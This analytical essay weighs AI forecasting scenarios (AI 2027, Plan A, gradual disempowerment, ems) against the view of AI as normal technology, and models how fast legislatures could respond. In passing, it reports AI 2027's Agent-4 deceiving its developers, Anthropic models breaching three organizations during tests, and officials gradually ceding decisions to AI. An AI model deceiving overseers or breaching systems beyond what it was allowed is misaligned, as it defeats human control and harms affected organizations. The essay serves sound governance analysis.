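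The reasons people give for acting would help distinguish a social singularity from an ordinary controversy. If people oppose data centres because they expect advanced AI, their opposition should grow as AI becomes more capable, even if their electricity bills fall. One lobbyist has proposed paying each neighbour of a data centre $300 a year towards utility bills. If that ended most of the opposition, the dispute would have been an ordinary one about who bears the costs.

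The response should also outlast public attention. One of the measures voters approved, in Maine, halts data centres for only 180 days. National politicians have struggled to turn agreement on the problem into law. In September the House voted 417–3 for a bill to protect electricity customers from data centres' costs, but Senate Democrats blocked it.

Most importantly, AI would have to develop differently. The 500 jurisdictions with bans or halts before the election are a little over 1 percent of America's counties, cities and townships, so companies can often build elsewhere. Stricter pricing may have more effect. When an Ohio utility began making its largest customers pay the costs they add to the grid, it cut its forecast of their demand from 30 gigawatts to 13. Even this would change how AI develops only if companies ended up with less computing power overall or used it differently.

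The letter from AI companies' employees in July 2026 and Governor Newsom's proposal to cap the use of AI to design its successors fit the theory better, because both are about what AI might become. If California passes such a cap and companies change how they train their models, Jedlička will have a much stronger case. Even then, it would be hard to tell how much legislators were acting on what they expected from AI and how much on damage already done, because they can now also point to the attack on Hugging Face.

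## The view that institutions set the pace

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations take that long to learn how to use a technology well. Most of the scenarios so far assume instead that very capable AI would change society soon after somebody built it.

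Calling AI a "normal" technology sounds more modest than Narayanan and Kapoor intend. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they accept that its capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they noted a surge of interest in their essay after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. They thought these new readers had misunderstood the essay. Its argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should change how convincing it is.

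### Four stages, each with its own speed

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages between a new AI method and a changed society. The table combines the obstacles described in the essay with programming examples from *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Scarce computing power, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
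| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Costly errors, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use a product | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Learning, and changing habits |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organizations, laws and norms adapt | Extreme personalization | Reorganization, regulation and the need for collective action |

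The gap between invention and innovation is widest where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive on harder roads and collect better data. This took more than two decades because developers could expand the driving at each stage only as far as safety allowed.

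The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospital use. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as setting insurance terms or assessing criminal risk. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

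The main evidence that institutions take decades to adapt to a new technology is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rearranged whole buildings around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They had to work out these changes by experiment, across many industries.

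This history shows that reorganization can take decades, but AI may not need as long. Electrification also required power stations and wiring, whereas AI reaches people through computers and phones they already own. Amodei lists many of the same obstacles and still expects up to a century of medical progress within a decade. The obstacles are real, but estimates of how long they will take to overcome depend mostly on the choice of historical comparison.

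### What slow diffusion would mean for the scenarios

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, politics could fall far behind AI capabilities without much harm. A parliament would only have to keep up with how AI is used in hospitals, schools and banks, which don't change very fast either. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that regulators can fail even at this. Social media companies spent years competing to make their feeds more compelling, while regulators were slow to act and researchers argued over what harm the feeds did.

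*AI 2027* conflicts with this view most directly. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that the world in 2027 would look pretty much like it did in 2025. They don't think an organization would give a system like the scenario's Agent-4 power over important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones. Their example is a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down long before anyone lets it run a factory.

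A trial period like this would catch a careless system, but probably not Agent-4, whose research for OpenBrain is brilliant. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and expect AI to help developers detect it. But OpenBrain's researchers do detect signs of deception, and the hard part is deciding whether to act on them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that countries will race to use AI recklessly. A country that puts unsafe AI in its hospitals or power grid mostly harms itself, and they point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants. But they explicitly leave out military AI. Fear of a rival's military advantage drives both the race in *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's Project, so their essay doesn't address the main reason governments in those scenarios act so quickly.

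Both the Project and Plan A depend on limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call policies that do this, such as export controls and licences, "nonproliferation", and they raise a strong objection to them. They expect the limits to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they worry that if many services rely on a few models, a single flaw could affect them all. They prefer resilience, which includes better defences against cyberattacks, protection for whistleblowers, several competing regulators and, more cautiously, wider access to AI.

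This leaves governments with an awkward choice. A government that takes over the labs in a panic will have concentrated power unnecessarily if AI turns out to be normal, but the wide access that Narayanan and Kapoor favour could make superintelligence harder to control if it is close. They acknowledge this and don't think a compromise would work. If society would have decades to adapt anyway, Plan A's delay is much less valuable, and its 200-fold growth in output during the 2030s would be implausible even without a limit on AI.

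Gradual disempowerment fits better with slow diffusion, since it could also take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control because more and more jobs will consist of directing and supervising AI, much as factory workers now monitor machines. They think businesses will insist on this because badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens once those mistakes become rare.

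Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the other side that if a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, either the person will become a rubber stamp or the firm will lose to a less careful competitor. They would rely instead on audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. These could keep a benefits system working as instructed, but they wouldn't give citizens any say in the instructions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI out-persuaded experts, don't quite refute this. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests that use small charitable donations, which people often make willingly. But they thought AI's speed would matter in only a few areas, such as chess. Persuasion seems to be one of those areas, because AI's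 lead over the coached debaters depended on how fast and how much it wrote.

This argument applies least to Hanson's ems. Much of the delay in electrification came from managers learning by trial and error. Ems running at a thousand times human speed would live through 40 years in about 15 days, though they would still have to wait for new factories to be built.

Jedlička's upheaval could happen even if Narayanan and Kapoor are entirely right. They expect AI to worsen inequality, job losses in some occupations and the concentration of power, and they note that the Industrial Revolution gave rise to socialism and Marxism. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says AI adoption feels dramatically faster than it is, because new capabilities reach everyone at once and people constantly have to decide whether to use them, while others tell them they'll be left behind. In the 1990s,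 by contrast, high prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet before they relied on it. Voters might act on the feeling that AI is spreading quickly long before it has changed most workplaces.

### The dispute over speed

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed this disagreement for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. (Language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised.) They distinguish between when a capability first exists, when widely available products use it, and when it measurably affects things like productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

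People who expect rapid change often cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in about two months. Their better argument is that a later AI that could learn on the job and adapt to each organization might remove many of the obstacles to its own use, and that firms and countries would be under pressure to adopt it before their rivals did. If so, electricity is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, because people had to redesign factories around the dynamo, whereas AI could help with the redesign.

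The other side replies that signing up for a chatbot is very different from reorganizing a company. Firms still have to deal with regulators, liability and opposition from workers, and physical industries need new equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ChatGPT apparently took about another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced its slower "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

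Studies of people at work also give mixed results. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group in which consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks that suited the model, but worse work on tasks that didn't. In a trial by METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, even though they thought the tools had made them 20 percent faster. That trial used tools from early 2025, so its result may not hold for current ones, but it is still a good reason to be careful with companies' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

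The lack of a clear effect on national statistics doesn't settle the matter either. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years investing in training and reorganization before a new technology pays off. Weak productivity growth could therefore mean that AI is spreading slowly or that a large effect is still to come. Sarma and colleagues suspect nobody will be able to resolve the dispute until much more capable systems meet these obstacles. By then it would be too late for a legislature to start preparing for the faster case.

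### Firms, regulators and AI companies in 2026

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes a test of whether AI is breaking with the past. AI resembles earlier technologies if labour markets, education and law adapt to it within years, but probably doesn't if it overwhelms them within months. In 2026 the answer depended a great deal on the institution.

American businesses were adopting AI fairly slowly. The Census Bureau asks them whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks, and the share answering yes rose from about 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If the share kept rising at that rate, it would reach half by early 2031, though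 new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate. The survey question also doesn't distinguish between a shop that used a chatbot once and a bank that has automated its call centre.

Large companies were adopting AI faster, but with little sign of higher profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, or extending them beyond trials, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if firms had bought the technology but not yet reorganized around it. Competition could produce the same result by forcing firms to pass their savings on to customers.

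European regulation shows that institutions can move both slowly and quickly. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and most of these duties were to start in August 2026. A law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The technical standards that companies need to comply with the Act weren't ready. The original Act took more than three years to pass, but the EU agreed to the delay about eight months after the European Commission proposed it.

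The delay is a clear example of institutional lag, in which rules and the bodies that enforce them change more slowly than the technology. It only partly supports the idea that institutions hold AI back, though. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the AI Act as one of the things that slow the spread of AI in high-risk areas, but when regulators aren't ready, the rules may be delayed while companies keep selling their products.

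AI companies have changed much faster. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. It later said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent six months earlier. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the second set relies on ratings by its own models. Even if the figures are too high, the company seems to have changed how it does its central work in about the time that AI use among American businesses rose by a few percentage points.

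Narayanan and Kapoor's account helps explain the difference. Programmers at an AI company avoid most of the obstacles that slow down a hospital, because they know the tools well, can test code within minutes, and don't need a regulator's approval to use it. But the work that AI companies can automate most easily is also the work that makes AI more capable, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion.

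### How strong is the loop inside the labs?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to work out when AI research would accelerate without any increase in human researchers or computing power. Their basic model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. Better algorithms directly make the next improvement easier or, more often, harder to find. They also make AI more capable, so it does more research.

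Progress accelerates by itself if a 1 percent rise in efficiency increases the rate of new improvements by more than 1 percent. The total effect is the direct effect plus the effect of efficiency on capability multiplied by the effect of capability on research. In an example with invented numbers, the direct effect is 0.4, efficiency raises capability by 0.5 percent for each percent, and capability raises research output by 0.8 percent for each percent. The total is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8, so the growth rate falls by about 13 percent each time efficiency doubles. If the effect of capability on research is 1.4 instead, the total is 1.1, and the growth rate rises by about 7 percent with each doubling.

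Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop isn't yet strong enough. For it to be, a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents launched, but they think the figure has been rising and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

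Their analysis also supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. AI might become much better at the narrow task of improving AI without improving as quickly at other valuable work. Even if AI could do all the research, companies might keep employing people because of regulation or slow adoption, and politics could delay the use of AI elsewhere.

An acceleration could also be brief, because shortages of computing power, data or human judgement might weaken the loop again. But even a brief lag could be harmful. A company or government far ahead for a year could win contracts, weaken its rivals or influence new laws, and keep those advantages long after everyone else had caught up technically.

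### Can a few people change the world before most firms adopt AI?

The number of firms using AI is mostly irrelevant to people who write scenarios. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that superintelligence in *AI 2027* develops in relative isolation in a lab, while AI in Narayanan and Kapoor's account advances through constant feedback from real use. OpenBrain, the lab in *AI 2027*, needs its own researchers, enough computing power and the support of a president, but it doesn't have to convince millions of businesses to reorganize. Sarma and colleagues describe the same possibility, in which capabilities rise very quickly inside a lab while the economy hardly changes and outsiders see little of it.

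Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a lab can't remove the most important obstacles by improving the design of its AI. A better model still lacks permission to act, access to the systems it would need to control, and the results of experiments nobody has run. They think people should concentrate on limiting AI systems' power, however capable the systems become. This is why the automation of AI research, which Scott Alexander treats as central to the disagreement, barely appears in their original essay. But in a footnote to the guide they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

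*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't a reason to reject the essay. The events of July 2026 are a better reason. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when people deploy AI, rather than when they develop it. But Anthropic's models breached three organizations during tests, without those organizations having to adopt anything.

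The damage was limited, and the stronger computer security that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would have helped. But slow adoption protects people only from AI that can't affect them without their consent. Even if a hospital takes ten years to decide whether to let AI diagnose its patients, an AI system that someone else is testing could break into its network at any time.

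## How the scenarios make society keep pace

If an AI system breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital's managers, the police and the legislature can respond only as fast as people can meet, argue and decide. Every scenario in which society keeps pace with AI has some way around this limit. The table compares these scenarios and includes the view of AI as a normal technology for contrast.

| Scenario | What changes fast | Who decides | Main mechanism | What stays slow | What has to be true |
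|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's ems | Work, population and the ems' own institutions | Em clans, firms and cities | Faster minds replace people | Human governments, travel and construction | Brain emulation arrives before other human-level AI |
| The Project in *Situational Awareness* | Control of the leading labs | The president and a small chain of command | Fewer people have to agree | Congress, courts and public debate | Officials think superintelligence is near and see it as a decisive weapon |
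| AI 2027 | Security policy and control of computing power | The president, OpenBrain's managers and a committee of ten | A race and a crisis | Congress, courts and treaties | AI automates AI research within months, and China stays close behind |
| Plan A | The economy, and later politics | The American and Chinese governments | An agreement slows AI down | Human debate, and trust between rivals | America chooses well for over a decade, and inspectors can find almost every chip |
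| Gradual disempowerment | Work, culture and administration | People on paper, and increasingly AI in practice | Competition rewards delegation to AI | Constitutions, job titles and public awareness | Resistance stays too weak to reverse the change |
| Jedlička's social singularity | Opinion, protest and then policy | Voters, workers, investors and politicians | People act on what they expect from AI | Possibly AI itself | Expectations are strong enough to change AI's course |
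| AI as normal technology | AI capabilities | Firms, regulators and users | None, because adoption sets the pace | Reorganization, rules and habits | AI does little harm before organizations adopt it |

Human deliberation is slow in nearly every scenario, and none of the scenarios has an existing parliament speeding up as much as AI does. Hanson describes fast parliaments, but they belong to ems, which are human brains emulated on computers.

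Changing one assumption in the last column can remove the need for a mechanism. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that governments would fight to control AGI if it were a single all-purpose oracle and army. But if AGI is more like "intelligence on tap", which thousands of firms combine with their own tools and knowledge, a government could keep AGI's military uses secret without running the whole industry. Officials would then have much less reason to exclude Congress.

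### A law that takes 24 months

A simple model shows how much AI could speed up a legislature. Its numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for any real one.

Suppose a law normally takes 24 months. Hearings and votes take 6 of them and need people. Research, drafting and paperwork take the other 18, and AI can do these *s* times as fast. If *h* is the share of the process that needs human time, the whole process becomes

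1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times as fast. In this case *h* is 6/24, or 0.25. With *s* = 10, the 18 months shrink to 1.8 and the law takes 7.8 months. With *s* = 100, it takes 6.2. Even if AI did its part instantly, the law would still take 6 months, so the process can never become more than four times as fast.

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to chip design. If writing the design is a fifth of the work and AI does it 20 times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.235 times as fast.

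In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo expects AI systems that think 100 times as fast as people to speed up social progress, but not to bring centuries of it in a year. He says people "only thinking at 1x speed" will limit the pace, though their fast AI assistants will raise it. He thinks this pace would be enough to destroy and rebuild political factions by 2037.

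But society might not have 6 months. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* quotes Plan A's estimate that, without a deal, superintelligence would arrive only two months after AI that outperforms top experts. A legislature that waited for AI to outperform top experts before acting would be too late, however good its AI assistants were.

People might also choose to hand over the hearings to AI. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) explains why some human work could remain even when AI is very capable. People have to say what they want, break the task into pieces, check the results and correct mistakes. AI can guess what they want in routine cases, and automatic tests can do much of the checking. But testing whether a law is consistent doesn't determine how much risk the public should bear. In Liang's model, better AI reduces the human work on each decision, but doubling the number of decisions in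 a task still roughly doubles the human work.

### What each mechanism does to the law

To see how far behind the law falls, suppose AI progress is also ten times as fast as it used to be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses a matching "century in a decade". The next table applies each mechanism to the same law. All the changes are invented, and every row except the first and the one about ems assumes that AI does the 18 months of other work ten times as fast.

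| Mechanism | What changes | Time to pass the law | AI progress meanwhile, at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 24 months | 20 years |
| AI assistance alone | Research and drafting speed up | 7.8 months | 6.5 years |
| Replacing the members | Ems do everything 1,000 times as fast | 17.5 hours | About a week |
| Fewer people | A two-week review replaces hearings and votes | 2.3 months | 1.9 years |
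| Race and crisis | Hearings and votes take 2 months, but AI progress doubles in speed | 3.8 months | 6.3 years |
| Delegation to AI | Officials take a week to approve what AI recommends | 2 months | 1.7 years |
| Slowing the technology | AI progress returns to its old rate | 7.8 months | 7.8 months |
| Anticipation | Work starts 6 months before the new AI arrives | 7.8 months, of which 1.8 come after its arrival | 1.5 years after its arrival |

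When ems replace the members, the hearings and votes speed up as well as the drafting. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives a general version of the formula in which each part of a process has its own speed-up. This version shows why physical work matters so much to ems. If one of the 24 months were spent on construction that nobody could speed up, the law would take just over a month instead of 17.5 hours, and the em economy would double in the meantime.

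The ems' institutions are faster, but they replace human ones. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* estimates that within two years the em economy would be thousands to perhaps billions of times the size of the human one. A human parliament could then keep all its authority over humans and still govern almost none of the economy.

**Reducing how many people must agree** shortens the time human decisions take by leaving most people out of them. In the example, 6 months of hearings become a two-week review, and the result is an executive order, not a law. The president saves time by bypassing Congress, which works no faster than before. If a legislature decided in advance who may stop a dangerous model, the response could be about as quick without bypassing the legislature.

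Better AI may encourage smaller groups. In Liang's model, the most efficient team size shrinks as AI improves, because each person gets more done and coordination takes up a larger share of the work. Smaller teams might be good for a software company, but a parliament has hundreds of members because they represent different people.

A crisis can make an existing institution act faster. Legislators cancel other business and vote within weeks on a bill that might otherwise have waited a year, as Congress did in March 2020. The legislature still makes the decision and is not replaced or bypassed, but its members may vote without having read the bill.

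But a race also speeds up AI. In the example, the crisis cuts the time the law takes from 7.8 months to 3.8, but AI improves twice as fast, so it advances almost as far in that time as it would have in the original 7.8 months.

**Competitive delegation to AI.** AI that drafts a law raises *s*, while AI that effectively decides it lowers *h*.

Liang's formula for how often to check AI's work shows how an AI that drafts decisions for an official could gradually come to make them. Suppose the AI gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time. If the official wants at least an 80 percent chance of no mistakes between checks, she has to check every 22 steps. At 99.9 percent accuracy, she can wait 223 steps. Each reduction in checking may be sensible, but after several she hardly knows the cases. Her office still exists and works faster than ever, but the AI is in effect making its decisions.

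Liang predicts that either AI can handle a whole task alone or the human work keeps growing with the task, with no smooth stage in between. He says this is the prediction most likely to be wrong, since an AI that learned during a task might need less and less guidance. If he is right, offices may keep much of their human work for years and then suddenly lose nearly all of it, which would make the loss easier to notice than Kulveit and colleagues fear.

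**Slowing the technology.** A slowdown leaves *h* and *s* alone and gives the legislature less to keep up with.

Slowing AI progress has no limit like the one on AI assistance. With *h* at 0.25, AI assistance can speed up the law at most fourfold, while returning AI progress from ten times its old rate to the old rate cuts the gap to a tenth. Parliaments can then keep roughly their usual procedures, but someone still has to build the new inspection system quickly.

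Institutions can also keep pace by acting early, without working any faster. The law still takes 7.8 months, but most of that time passes before the new AI arrives. However, legislators then have to write rules for systems they haven't seen, and they may guess wrong.

Anticipation can also make the problem worse. If investors respond first, the extra money may make the new AI arrive earlier by more than the 6 months the legislature gained.

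### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that each step waits for the one before. *Between Spark and Silicon* warns that real work isn't like this, and that a faster tool may save no time if its output would have been ready before a compulsory review anyway. If a bill is ready in March but the committee meets in September, using AI to draft it in an afternoon won't get it reviewed any sooner.

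In other ways the model may be too pessimistic. A legislature could perhaps accept a good AI analysis in place of some of its hearings, which would bring the minimum below 6 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a similar limit for research in which AI has unlimited computing power but people still have to do some of the tasks. If AI does three quarters of the tasks, its formula gives a limit of four times what the people could do alone when no task can substitute for another, and 16 times when tasks can partly substitute for each other (an elasticity of 0.5).

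Disagreement could make the law take longer again. The model treats hearings as a fixed amount of work, but lobbyists and opposition parties have AI too. If they submit ten times as many amendments and the hearings grow from 6 months to 9, the law takes 10.8 months. More information won't necessarily settle the disagreement, because people who agree about what a policy would do can still want different things.

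Legitimacy is harder to quantify, and the time it takes to pass a law doesn't reflect it or the problems that can arise without it. Hearings take time partly because they let the losing side speak, and people are more likely to obey a law they dislike if they had a fair chance to stop it. A committee that decides in two weeks may save five months but then spend years in court, or find that local officials refuse to cooperate.

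The model also counts a law as finished even if it doesn't work. Suppose a rushed law takes 3.8 months but has an even chance of failing, and the legislature has to start again with the same odds each time one fails. Getting a law that works then takes 7.6 months on average, only slightly less than the 7.8 months the calmer process takes.

Jedlička points out that early choices about a technology can be hard to reverse because others build on them, so starting again may not be possible. Parliament settled Britain's railway "gauge war" with a single act in 1846, and most British trains still run on the width it chose. The choice did little harm because almost any common width would have been better than several. A hasty decision about who commands a superintelligence could last as long and matter far more.

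### Which mechanisms work together

Racing, decision-making by small groups and delegation to AI reinforce each other, and AI 2027 combines all three. Fear of a rival gives a president a reason to exclude Congress, and the few people still involved in decisions have too much to read, so they rely on AI.

Delegation can also be combined with a slowdown. Plan A gives people AI forecasters and several years to find out which ones to trust. Kokotajlo would also prefer AI companies to automate many other jobs first and their own last. In the model, *s* would then rise in ministries and parliaments before AI research accelerated. The order is now closer to the reverse, since AI companies have adopted their own tools much faster than most other organizations.

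In Hanson's version of replacement, society needs to prepare in advance because the transition may take only five years. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he suggests being ready to loosen regulations quickly and even teaching children to be willing to emigrate to the new civilization.

The Project and Plan A are much harder to combine. Both would give governments great power over AI companies and guard the trained models. But Aschenbrenner wants researchers in a secure facility where China can't learn their methods, while Plan A requires them to publish their methods so that China can check them. A government that had spent two years keeping its research secret would have to reverse that policy to offer China Plan A's deal.

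An AI race and an agreed slowdown cannot happen at the same time. *AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations, treats an arms race and diplomacy as separate futures, and warns that a policy designed for only one future could leave governments unprepared for another. In one of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, the economy grows substantially, but the race pushes safety aside and international cooperation is weak.

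A race can still lead to a slowdown. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* explains that China has more reason to sign a deal to slow down as AI improves, because falling behind becomes more frightening. A deal would be harder to reach if America lost its lead. The leading American companies have the opposite incentive, and Plan A predicts that they will strongly oppose a deal. The best time for an agreement may therefore be when one country is clearly ahead but its government, unlike its companies, is too worried about AI to take comfort in its lead.

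A slowdown can also end in a worse race. Kokotajlo warns that if countries kept building data centres under an agreement that later collapsed, they might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as when they signed it. AI would then improve faster than if the race had never stopped, leaving legislators even less time. Plan A proposes building China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where each country's rival could easily seize them, so that the owner would destroy its own chips first if the agreement collapsed. Both governments would have to do this within days, when each most wanted to keep its computers.
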